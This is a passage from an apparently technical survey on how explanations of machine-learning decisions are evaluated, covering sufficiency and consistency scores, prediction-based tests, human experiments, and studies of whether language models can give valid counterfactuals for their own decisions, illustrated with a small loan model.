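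This translation discards thresholds and directions, so it can make a false explanation look like a correct one. The credit officer blames two open debts "on this income", so the officer's note contains the same two features as the debt option. The two explanations get a perfect similarity of 1, although the officer's advice is wrong.

Free text may also mention a feature only to rule it out as a reason. The longer correct explanation is that the income is too low and that neither fewer debts nor a guarantor would have helped. A program that just collected feature names would wrongly list debts and guarantor as reasons.

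Low overlap doesn't prove an error either. A sufficient rule needs to share only one feature with each valid counterfactual, so the rule "debts at least 2, no guarantor" and the debt option have an overlap score of 1/3 although both are correct.

### Inputs covered

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, instead treat an explanation as a claim about a set of inputs. They define two scores:

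consistency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ gets the same explanation as x )

sufficiency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x applies to x′ )

Here f is the model and x′ is a random input from the population of interest. Averaging over x gives a score for the whole explanation method. In the paper's example, a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency concerns only the photographs that get this explanation, while sufficiency concerns every photograph with a zebra in it, including one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

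Suppose a method explains the loan model's refusals with "debts at least 2" whenever the applicant has that many debts, and never uses this explanation for approvals. Twelve inputs get the explanation and the model refuses all of them, so the explanation's consistency is 100%. But the condition also holds for four inputs that the model approves, so the explanation's sufficiency is 12 out of 16, or 75%. For rules, sufficiency is the same as precision.

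Consistency is a weak test, because any explanation that reveals the decision will pass. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because the total of its scores reveals the model's output. Arbitrary scores with the right total would also pass, as would any text that correctly states the decision, whatever reason it gives.

Sufficiency is stricter than consistency, but measuring it requires a way to tell whether an explanation applies to another input. This is easy for rules. LIME and SHAP scores come with no stated range of inputs to which they apply, so Dasgupta and colleagues analyse only their consistency.

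For counterfactuals, they use the fact that the nearest input with a different decision implies something about all closer inputs, namely that they get the same decision as the original. The counterfactual becomes a rule that covers every input x″ with

d(x, x″) < d(x, x′)

where x′ is now the counterfactual and d is the distance. Under Gower distance, the debt option is 0.22 from the applicant. Only five inputs are closer, including the applicant's own, and the model refuses all five, so the sufficiency is 100%.

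The guarantor option (income 3, debts 2, guarantor) is 0.44 away. Sixteen inputs are closer and the model approves three of them, so the option's sufficiency is 81%. It is still a valid counterfactual, and it scores below 100% only because the translation adds a claim that the model would approve no closer input. Under L1 distance, both options are equally far from the applicant and both score 100%.

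The translation also omits the main claim of a counterfactual, that the changed input gets a different decision, so an invalid counterfactual can get a perfect score. For example, income 3 with two debts and no guarantor is one step from the applicant, so the only closer input is the applicant's own, which the model refuses. The evaluator therefore has to check validity separately.

For free text, the reader has to decide where the boundaries are. If "too low" means at most 2, the sentence about income has a sufficiency of 100%. If it means at most 3, the sentence covers 24 inputs, the model refuses 18 of them, and sufficiency falls to 75%.

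In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) show how badly people can go wrong when they guess the range of scores that other words will get. In one film review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 towards a positive verdict. A reader would expect words more positive than "memorable" to score at least as high. Zhou and colleagues tested this expectation as a rule on other reviews, and it held for only 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it hold for about 90%, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which contains about 71% of all words' scores anyway. This check only compares the rule with SHAP's scores, so it doesn't show whether those scores describe the model correctly.

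### Estimating the scores from a sample

Dasgupta and colleagues estimate both scores without listing all inputs. The evaluator draws n inputs from the population and records the decision and the explanation for each. To estimate sufficiency, the evaluator takes each input in turn, finds the other sampled inputs to which its explanation applies, and calculates the share with the same decision:

estimate = (1/n) Σ sᵢ/mᵢ

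Here mᵢ is the number of other inputs to which explanation i applies, and sᵢ is the number of those with the same decision. An explanation that applies to no other input in the sample counts as 0. To measure consistency, mᵢ instead counts the other inputs that get the same explanation.

The mean squared error is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)) )²

where the sum runs over all explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that get explanation π, and q(π) is the share to which it applies (or, for consistency, p(π) again). The term 4/n covers ordinary sampling noise. The other term covers the downward bias from explanations that match nothing else in the sample, and it shrinks slowly if the method gives many different explanations.

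The general bound from Dasgupta and colleagues requires about 6,800 sampled inputs for every distinct explanation to guarantee a typical error of 0.1. Far fewer can be enough in practice. They tested decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true scores were 1. With 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 inputs, or about two per explanation.

If every explanation is unique, no sample is large enough to estimate a method's scores reliably. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two methods can give the same explanations on every finite sample even though one method's scores are 1 and the other's are 0.5. They also tested methods that highlight words in film reviews. Highlighting the word with the most weight in the model got an estimated sufficiency of 0.71, Anchors got 0.61, and always highlighting the first word got 0.48. Because no two reviews were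 the same, highlighting the entire review got 0, although its true score is 1.

Free-text explanations have the same problem, since a language model rarely writes exactly the same explanation twice. An evaluator can group similar explanations, but the choice of grouping affects the result. On the Adult census data, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02 with exact scores and 0.95 after coarse rounding. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left consistency at 0, while keeping only the sign of each score raised it to 0.33.

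The best form of explanation can also depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four methods in one group (0.934) and SHAP was the most consistent in the other (0.885).

### Predictions

In counterfactual simulatability, the observer who predicts the model's outputs translates the explanation, so the evaluator doesn't have to. The next table compares this measure with the previous two for the loan applicant. The last column is the normalized gain on the 31 other inputs.

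Given a rule, the observer simply assumes that the model refuses everyone the rule covers and approves everyone else. Given a counterfactual, the observer assumes that the model approves everyone who does at least as well as the counterfactual on the changed features and refuses everyone else.

| Explanation | Features | Inputs covered | Sufficiency | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: income at most 2 | income | 16 | 100% | 67% |
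| Rule: debts at least 2, no guarantor | debts, guarantor | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Rule: debts at least 2 | debts | 16 | 75% | 0% |
| Debt option | income, debts | 5 | 100% | 67% |
| Guarantor option | income, guarantor | 16 | 81% | 67% |

The rule about debts and a guarantor has no exceptions, but it doesn't improve the observer's predictions, because the observer wrongly expects approval for 12 applicants to whom it doesn't apply. The false debts rule produces the same gain, so this measure can't distinguish a false explanation from a true one that the observer applies to cases it doesn't cover.

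Two explanations can also produce equal gains but teach the observer different things. With the income rule, the observer is wrong about the four applicants with a higher income, at least two debts and no guarantor, while with the debt option, the observer is wrong about the four with the same incomes and debts who do have a guarantor. Someone with both explanations could be sure of 24 of the 32 decisions, so a rule and a counterfactual may be more useful together than either score indicates.

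### Attributed sentences and step-by-step reasoning

Hong and Roth, in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), used this measure to compare several kinds of explanation put into words. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, which doesn't always contain an answer. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both questions. GPT-5-mini, as the observer, predicted the second answer from the first question and answer, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

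Some explanations came from an attribution method that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A template was then filled in with the most influential sentence, word, or both. In another version, a language model rewrote the same evidence more fluently. The models also explained themselves, either after answering or by reasoning step by step beforehand. The table gives the increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

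| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewriting of the evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The gains for sentences should be interpreted carefully. The observer's prompt doesn't include the passage, so an explanation that quotes a sentence also supplies part of the source text. One question is who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The quoted sentence contains Arthur Woolf's name, but it also describes his 1804 invention of a method to reduce heating and cooling. The fluent version leaves this out, so it would be less helpful if the second question were about the earlier invention.

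Extra text explains only part of the gain. For Llama, randomly chosen sentences improved predictions by only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential ones. But the advantage depends heavily on the observer. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the gain from influential sentences fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9.

Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with or without their explanations, and then gave it the second question and the passage. Training on sentence explanations changed its prediction accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Learning from explanations is a different task from reading them, but this result adds to the doubt about the sentence explanations.

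The large gains from step-by-step reasoning don't necessarily come from information about a particular model. As a control, Hong and Roth gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers.

| Model whose answers the observer predicts | Gain from its own reasoning | Gains from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.0 | 19.0 and 22.8 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 and 17.4 |
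| Qwen 2.5 | 22.3 | 20.1 and 21.8 |

On average, borrowed reasoning produced 87% to 94% of the gain from a model's own reasoning. This is close to the 88% to 95% that Mayne and colleagues found with different models and tasks. Most of the gain therefore comes from information about the passage and the question that any competent reader could provide.

In one of the paper's examples of a successful explanation, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The observer can conclude that the model will decline to answer, without learning anything special about how that model works.

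### Experiments with people

Early experiments with people found few clear differences between forms. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 trained students to predict the outputs of models of film reviews and income before and after seeing explanations. The students made 2,166 predictions, covering both new inputs and edited versions of the explained inputs. Unlike Ribeiro and colleagues, who had reported better results for Anchors, Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, even if an Anchors rule didn't apply.

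Anchors improved students' accuracy at predicting the model's output by 0.9 points on new inputs and 5.7 on edited ones. Explanations that showed a path of changes leading to a counterfactual lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on new inputs and raised it by 2.5 on edited ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the margins of error were 8 to 12 points, so the study could have missed useful effects. The clearest gains came from LIME on the income data (11.3 points) and from explanations that pointed to similar cases on edited inputs (9.5 points). The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

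Rules are at a disadvantage in such a test because they may not apply to the edited input. In one example, the anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit replaced with "teary". The rule no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new prediction.

*Evaluating XAI* (Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based with example-based explanations of a simulated system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. The rules gave the thresholds at which the advice would change. The examples were two past situations as similar as possible to the present case, one with the same advice and one with different advice. In an experiment with 45 people, rules made it much easier to name the deciding factor but didn't significantly improve predictions of the advice. People who felt they understood the system were no better at either task.

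Whether rules helped depends on whether explanations are compared by features (can people name the deciding factor?) or by predictions (can people predict the advice?). People can also predict decisions without being able to name the reason. In a newer experiment, reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only about half of the participants who predicted at least 80% of an AI's decisions correctly could name the rule behind them.

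*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a larger test with 340 people. One group saw a decision tree that approximated a model, another saw a weight for each feature, and a third saw a mixture. All three groups predicted the model's outputs and then tried to change them by editing one feature, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory.

| Task | Decision tree | Weights |
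|---|---|---|
| Predict mushroom class, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict wine quality, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the wine quality prediction | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules did better for mushrooms, where the relationships between features and the outcome were less linear, but people found the rules hard to remember. There was no significant difference when people tried to change the mushroom predictions. The study excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results apply to people who understood the displays.

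Other experiments measure whether people make better decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 179 people to judge four loan applications with help from an AI that was wrong about two of them. People judged 0.31 more applications correctly on average after seeing counterfactuals from DiCE, while rules from Anchors made no significant difference. But people were most satisfied with the rules and least with the counterfactuals.

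This is weaker evidence for counterfactuals than it may seem, because Chae and colleagues compared each group's decisions before and after the explanations but did not test whether one group improved more than another. The group given feature importance scores also improved slightly, by about 0.2 applications, but not significantly. Better loan decisions also don't prove that people understood the model better.

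Explanations can also make decisions worse by persuading people. In a second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, the system's advice was wrong a third of the time. People followed it more often when it came with rules or examples than when it came with no explanation, but they didn't make more correct decisions.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested interval counterfactuals, a form between a rule and a counterfactual that gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single changed input. The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help. Only those given interval counterfactuals did significantly better than the control group, which saw no explanations, but the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant. When participants later had to guess the AI's predictions without seeing explanations,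 no group did better than the control group.

People's preferences also depend on the situation. In a small smart-home study with 17 people (Trapp and Sadeghi, 2025, *From Facts to Foils*), participants preferred causal explanations when time was short and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem.

Because such experiments are slow and expensive, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether 14 language models could rank forms of explanation as people do. They argue that a model doesn't have to match people's scores. It will rank two forms correctly if

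|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average human results for the two forms and ε₁ and ε₂ are the model's errors in estimating them. But the differences between forms are often small. In a human experiment that Kenny and colleagues used for comparison, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. Their accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither. A language model that overestimated causal explanations by three points more than counterfactuals would reverse their order.

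In another test, Kenny and colleagues compared the models' rankings of three kinds of explanation with those from healthcare professionals who had used the explanations to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive correlation with the human ranking, but the confidence interval was entirely above zero for only five. Half of all possible rankings of three items correlate positively with any given ranking, so a positive correlation here is weak evidence that a particular model can replace human participants.

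## What do cases with a known right explanation show?

Researchers can also build test cases with a known right explanation and check whether a method finds it. They commonly get this reference explanation in one of five ways, which differ in what the reference correctly describes.

| Source of the reference | What it describes |
|---|---|
| A model with a readable rule | The model |
| The model's decision on every possible input | The model's behaviour, but not how it reaches its decisions |
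| Synthetic data with a known formula for the labels | The data, and the model only if it learned that formula |
| A causal model of the data | What a change would do in the real or simulated world |
| Human annotation | People's reasons |

The loan model provides the first two kinds of reference. A method that Riccardo Guidotti published in 2021 generates transparent models with known correct explanations, so researchers don't have to write such models by hand. The software library teex uses this method to label artificial data. Its *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* ("g.t." stands for ground truth) covers feature scores, and its *Generating data with available g.t. decision rule explanations* covers rules.

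Synthetic data are a less direct reference, because a model trained on them may learn something other than the formula behind the labels. Suppose simulated borrowers repay exactly when their income is at least 3, but training on a few of their records produces the loan model, which refuses an applicant with income 3, two debts and no guarantor. "Two debts and no guarantor" is the correct explanation of this refusal, but it would score zero against the formula, which depends only on income.

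DFKI points out that such comparisons assume that a model with accurate predictions makes them for the intended reasons, and cites a recommendation to test only cases that the model gets right with enough confidence. This would exclude the applicant with income 3, who would have repaid, but keep the usual applicant (income 2, debts 2, no guarantor), for whom the correct rule about debts and a guarantor would still score zero.

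Sometimes researchers can't build a proper reference and use a substitute. In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) explain why a classifier labels a bird a cardinal and not a summer tanager by highlighting the parts of the image that distinguish the two. They had no correct explanations for comparison, so they scored the highlights on a related task, locating image regions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a word that influences a language model's prediction and builds "pseudo-ground truth" explanations around it, because fully faithful explanations are unavailable.

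### Rules with known features

*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* compares its rule method with Anchors on synthetic data in which the relevant features depend strongly on each other. The data come from a known process, so the shortest correct rules are also known. Rules from Anchors had 10 conditions on average, while rules from the paper's method had 2. Anchors found 80% of the relevant features, but 48% of the features it named were irrelevant. The paper's method found all the relevant features, and 3% of the features it named were irrelevant.

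In one example, the relevant features are X₁, X₂ and Z₁. Anchors returned a rule that omits X₂. Two of its five conditions concern X₁ and Z₁, and the other three concern irrelevant features.

An irrelevant condition only makes a rule narrower than necessary, but a missing feature is more serious because the decision may depend on it. Solver checks found that rules from Anchors were often too short. This is compatible with the synthetic test's result, because a method that adds conditions until its samples show enough precision can both include irrelevant conditions and leave out necessary ones. The synthetic test dates from 2021 and comes from the developers of a competing method, so its percentages are not a general error rate for Anchors.

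### Right about the model, wrong about the world

A causal model can show whether a suggested change would affect the outcome that a model predicts, and not just the prediction. Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, simulated students with seven features, including grades, age and gender, and used known equations to calculate an outcome for each student. A classifier learned to predict whether the outcome was above average, and DiCE generated counterfactuals for the classifier. Smith then worked out what each change would do in the simulated world, using a method developed by Judea Pearl:

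1. Use the student's actual record to calculate the part of each equation that the features don't explain. These personal circumstances stay the same.
2. Set the changed features to their new values, regardless of what normally causes them.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on those features, including the outcome.

Smith tested ten counterfactuals for each of three causal structures. In 10 of the 30 cases, the outcome was not in the class that DiCE had indicated.

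The clearest failures involved x₃, a grade that depends on the outcome but doesn't affect it. A classifier can still use x₃ for prediction, just as wet grass is evidence of rain. DiCE suggested raising one student's x₃ from 58.9 to 69.7, which changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the outcome at 64, below the average of about 67. All five conflicts that Smith reports for this structure involve a change to x₃.

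In another structure, the feature x₇ affects x₃, which affects the outcome. DiCE lowered one student's x₆ and slightly raised x₇, but kept x₃ fixed. In the simulated world, x₃ rises with x₇. The outcome was 79.08, above the cutoff of 79.07, so the student stayed in the original class.

The overall conflict rate of one in three is rough. Smith did the calculations by hand and describes the results as inconclusive. Two other counterfactuals in the wet-grass structure change only x₇, which has no effect on the outcome there, yet Smith's table shows the outcome rising from 64.1 to 73.1. If the table lists the changes correctly, that structure had seven conflicts, not five. Some conflicts may also be ordinary classifier errors. In the third structure, the table puts a student with an outcome of 94.1 in the lower class and students with 92.6 and 92.9 in the upper class, which is inconsistent with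 any single cutoff.

These conflicts matter most when a model predicts something that it doesn't control, such as an exam result or a disease. The loan model decides the application, so the debt option (income 3, debts 1) gets the applicant the loan. But if the applicant pays off a debt with money borrowed privately from a cousin, the model approves the application even though the applicant is no better able to repay. The counterfactual is right about the model but would mislead anyone who took it as advice on becoming creditworthy.

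### Language models and their own decision boundaries

Language models can write counterfactuals for their own decisions. Validity is easy to check by submitting the changed input in a new conversation. Checking whether a smaller change would have been enough is much harder, because there are too many possible texts to try.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this problem with small sets of records described in words. The income data contain 1,920 people, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. The house price data contain 1,600 houses, and the heart disease data 1,936 patients. A language model first gave a yes-or-no prediction for every record, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. It then changed each record to try to reverse its prediction. The predictions don't have to be correct, because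 the reference is the model's own behaviour.

With every prediction recorded, the researchers could find the nearest record with the opposite prediction. They measured how much further the model's counterfactual went:

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

Here z is the original record, z′ is the model's counterfactual, z* is the nearest valid counterfactual, and d is the Gower distance. An excess distance of 0 means no valid counterfactual is closer, and one near 1 means the change overshot by almost the full width of the dataset. For the loan applicant, the debt option is the nearest valid counterfactual, so its excess distance is 0. Income 4 with no debts and a guarantor has an excess distance of 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56.

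Mayne and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table shows averages over the seven models, first for requests that didn't mention the size of the change and then for requests that asked for the smallest change.

| Measure | Request | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Any change | 97% | 96% | 98% |
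| Validity | Smallest change | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Excess distance | Any change | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excess distance | Smallest change | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact minimum found | Any change | 8.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Exact minimum found | Smallest change | 18% | 12% | 14% |

Across all three datasets, the models found an exact minimum in 2.9% of cases when they could make any change and in 14.9% when asked for the smallest one. No model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

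When free to make any change, the models usually changed far too much. To get a predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, in 46% of cases. This counterfactual is valid, but it reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3's prediction passes $1.5 million. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to get the target prediction, so their counterfactuals were false descriptions of their own behaviour.

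The low excess distances for the smallest changes are partly a selection effect. The average includes only valid counterfactuals, and a tiny change is valid mainly when the record was already close to the decision boundary. A score of 0.02 therefore doesn't show that the models could find a boundary further away.

### Why the smallest changes failed

Mayne and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the failures. To check whether the models' predictions varied too much to have a clear boundary, they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording. The trade-off between validity and small changes also remained under other distance measures and under 20 rewordings of the request for a counterfactual. All of these checks used only Llama.

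Another possibility was that the models couldn't calculate Gower distance. The models without step-by-step reasoning picked the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time, so difficulty with the calculation may have held them back. But o3 picked correctly every time, and its smallest changes were still valid in only 32% to 50% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The researchers then read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning. The samples compared distances correctly but never addressed how the model itself would classify the changed house. They described the classification as if it came from another model that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't query. Telling the model to consider at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

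This suggests that the models could not predict their own answers well enough. They had to write their counterfactuals without being able to test them. Good counterfactuals for these models are not hard to get, because anyone who can query a model can find the exact minimum in such a small dataset by trying every record, as the researchers did.

### When validity, closeness and human reasons diverge

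Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got much higher validity with ordinary text. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to make minimal edits that would change their own answers. The texts were film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, and short passages, for which they judged whether a statement followed. The study reports validity as a flip rate, together with two other main measures:

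closeness = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

overlap = edits inside passages marked by annotators / all edits

Larger models changed their answers far more often. On film reviews, the average flip rate over three kinds of prompt was 4% for the smallest Llama model and 89% for the largest. Across all settings, model size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the flip rate and 0.78 with overlap, but only 0.32 with closeness.

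One kind of prompt made the model list the words its answer was based on before editing them. The film review results below show how the measures can diverge.

| Model | Prompt | Flip rate | Closeness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | List the words first | 3.5% | 0.826 | 0.295 |
| Qwen 32B | Edit directly | 92.0% | 0.742 | 0.425 |
| Qwen 32B | List the words first | 82.4% | 0.897 | 0.602 |

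Llama 1B scores well on closeness although its edits almost never change its answer. Listing the words first made Qwen 32B's edits smaller and increased their overlap with what people had marked, but it also made them less likely to change the model's answer. An evaluator who looked only at closeness and overlap would prefer the less valid counterfactuals.

Kalyvas and colleagues found that listing the words first raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 comparisons with direct editing, but lowered it for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. They conclude that listing the words first lowers faithfulness, which may hold for larger Qwen models but not in general.

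Even at the study's highest overlap, 0.61, nearly two in five edits were outside the marked passages. If the counterfactual is valid, these edits may be unnecessary, or the model may rely on words that people ignore. Undoing the edits one at a time would show which is the case.

Llama 3.1 70B changed its own answer with 82% to 96% of its edits in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, but the similar Llama 3.3 70B did so with only 10% to 25% of its attempts at the smallest change in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The tasks probably explain much of the gap. To reverse a film review, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging", and almost any reader would agree on the new answer. Making the smallest change to a house, however, requires the model to identify the size at which its own prediction changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also couldn't find the nearest valid text, so an edit could count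 as close even if a much smaller one would have worked.

The results on model size also seem to conflict, since the 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between general ability and performance. Both results could be right if size stops helping once a model is moderately capable. The 2026 study of free-text explanations by Mayne and colleagues suggests this may happen, because explanations from the Qwen 3 family became more faithful as the models grew, but proprietary models showed no clear trend. Kalyvas and colleagues included models with as few as 1 billion parameters, while the smallest open model in the 2025 study had 27 billion.

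### Tests on newer models

The models in the 2025 study are several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a test of current models on complete sets of records. The 2026 study of free-text explanations included newer models, but it tested whether observers could predict the answer to a given case, which is easier than finding the nearest case with a different answer. Explanations in that study misled observers more often when the cases differed in some of the features that mattered most. In the income data, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every observer when the two people differed in education, while differences in sex or race had no such effect.

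*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested counterfactuals from six models, including GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Each model answered 150 medical exam questions, then tried to make a small, realistic change to each case so that a specified different answer would be correct. Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. The best model, MedGemma 27B, made valid changes in 63.3% of cases, though it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly.

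In one valid case, the question asked for a loading dose of heparin, which is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units for a 50 kg patient. MedGemma doubled the weight, which raised the dose to the target of 3,000 units. In an invalid case, GPT-4o mini had to change the most specific biopsy finding for a patient with bowel inflammation. It changed the patient's sex from male to female instead, and its answer stayed the same.

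The low success rate can't be compared directly with the results for complete sets of records. The target was the first answer option that differed from the model's own, and Deb Purkayastha and colleagues didn't check whether any small change could make that option correct. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician reviewed its judgements. Some attempts may therefore have failed because the request was impossible or the judgement was wrong.

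### Do the results carry over to ordinary use?

Mayne and colleagues expect models that fail with two to four features to struggle with more complex data too. This is plausible for numerical boundaries, which become harder to find as features are added. But the results for film reviews show that long inputs can be easier if a few obvious words decide the answer. How easily a model can guess its own boundary may matter more than the number of features.

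Planted causes are usually simple, and the evaluator knows where to look for them. This is why Karvonen and colleagues study behaviour that models show without a planted hint. For the same reasons, passing a test with a planted cause is weak evidence that a method will find subtle causes in ordinary use. Failing one is stronger evidence against the method, provided that the reference explanation is right about the model and the method was meant for that kind of input.

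Scoring against a single reference can also penalize correct explanations. The guarantor option (income 3, debts 2, guarantor) is as valid as the debt option, but it has an excess distance of 0.22 under Gower distance. The excess would be 0 under L1 or the numerical distance from *FlowCF*.

When evaluators can check every input, they can list all the correct answers and compare each explanation with the closest correct answer. For the loan applicant, they would accept both the income rule and the rule about debts and a guarantor. The list can get long even for fairly small models. The German credit decisions had dozens of minimal change sets each, on average.

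## What can be concluded when explanations disagree and none is trusted?

Two explanations of the same decision can differ because at least one is wrong, because the decision has several correct explanations, or because the explanations answer different questions. Disagreement proves an error only if no model could make both explanations true.

Showing that one of two contradictory explanations is wrong doesn't show that the other is right. Suppose one method explains the refusal of the loan applicant (income 2, debts 2, no guarantor) with "if debts are at least 2, refuse", and another explains the approval of a neighbour (income 3, debts 2, guarantor) with "if there is a guarantor, approve". Eight possible inputs meet both conditions, and the model can't both refuse and approve them, so at least one rule is false. Here both are false, because the model approves four of the eight inputs and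 refuses the other four.

The income rule and the rule about debts and a guarantor also look very different, but both are correct, so they don't contradict each other. Valid counterfactuals can't contradict each other either. Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that there may be several ways to reach an outcome, and that a varied set of counterfactuals may help people more than the single smallest change. Brughmans and colleagues write that a counterfactual cannot be wrong, because the suggested change always alters the decision. This is true only of counterfactuals that pass a validity check, and many published methods sometimes produce ones that don't.

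### Different questions

Feature attributions often differ because the methods measure different things. The applicant's SHAP scores given earlier, −5/24 for income and −2/24 each for debts and guarantor, come from a comparison with all 32 inputs. If SHAP compares the applicant only with the 16 inputs without a guarantor, income and debts get −1/8 each and the guarantor gets 0. A method that changes one feature at a time gives all three a score of 0, because no single change leads to approval. All of these scores are correct, but a reader who saw only the rankings would think the methods disagreed about the model.

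Such differences are usually called the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. For most of them, disagreement meant that the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all thought that scores were not comparable between methods.

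Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tabular data, text and images. On tabular data, Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, and so did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

A simple model with output 3a + 2b, where a = 1 and b = 5, suggests why explanations can disagree. Gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature, which gives 3 for a and 2 for b. SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the input and gets the same result. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 3 and 10. Integrated Gradients also gives 3 and 10 if it starts from zero. So a has a larger effect per unit of change, but b contributes more to this output.

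Some of the agreement in these studies is automatic. Brughmans and colleagues contrast the wide disagreement among counterfactuals with the 100% agreement that Krishna and colleagues found on the seven most important features. But that figure comes from reoffending data with only seven features, so any two methods would select the same seven. For the top five features, Brughmans and colleagues give a range of 79% to 100% agreement, but two random choices of five features out of seven would overlap by 71% on average.

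### Can a consensus serve as the reference?

When several methods agree on an explanation, it is reasonable to accept it as correct and score other explanations against it only to the extent that the methods make different mistakes. If three methods are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if two of the three always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single method.

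Many explanation methods are closely related. The counterfactual methods WIT and NICE(none) both search the training data for a similar person who got a different decision. Brughmans and colleagues found that, for a random forest, each method changed more than 95% of the features that the other changed. Misleading training data would probably distort both methods' explanations in the same way.

The next table shows how this can affect a consensus. Suppose three rule-finding methods use a loan database with no guarantors and all return the false debts rule. Two other methods query the model more widely and return correct rules. Each rule's score is the average Jaccard similarity between the features it uses and those used by each of the other four methods' rules.

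| Rule for refusal | Methods that return it | Correct? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts at least 2 | 3 | no | 0.63 |
| Debts at least 2, no guarantor | 1 | yes | 0.38 |
| Income at most 2 | 1 | yes | 0 |

The false rule gets the highest score, and one of the correct rules gets the lowest possible score. If only one method had used the incomplete database, the false rule would have tied at 0.25 with the rule about debts and a guarantor. Its lead comes entirely from the two extra methods, which add no information about the model.

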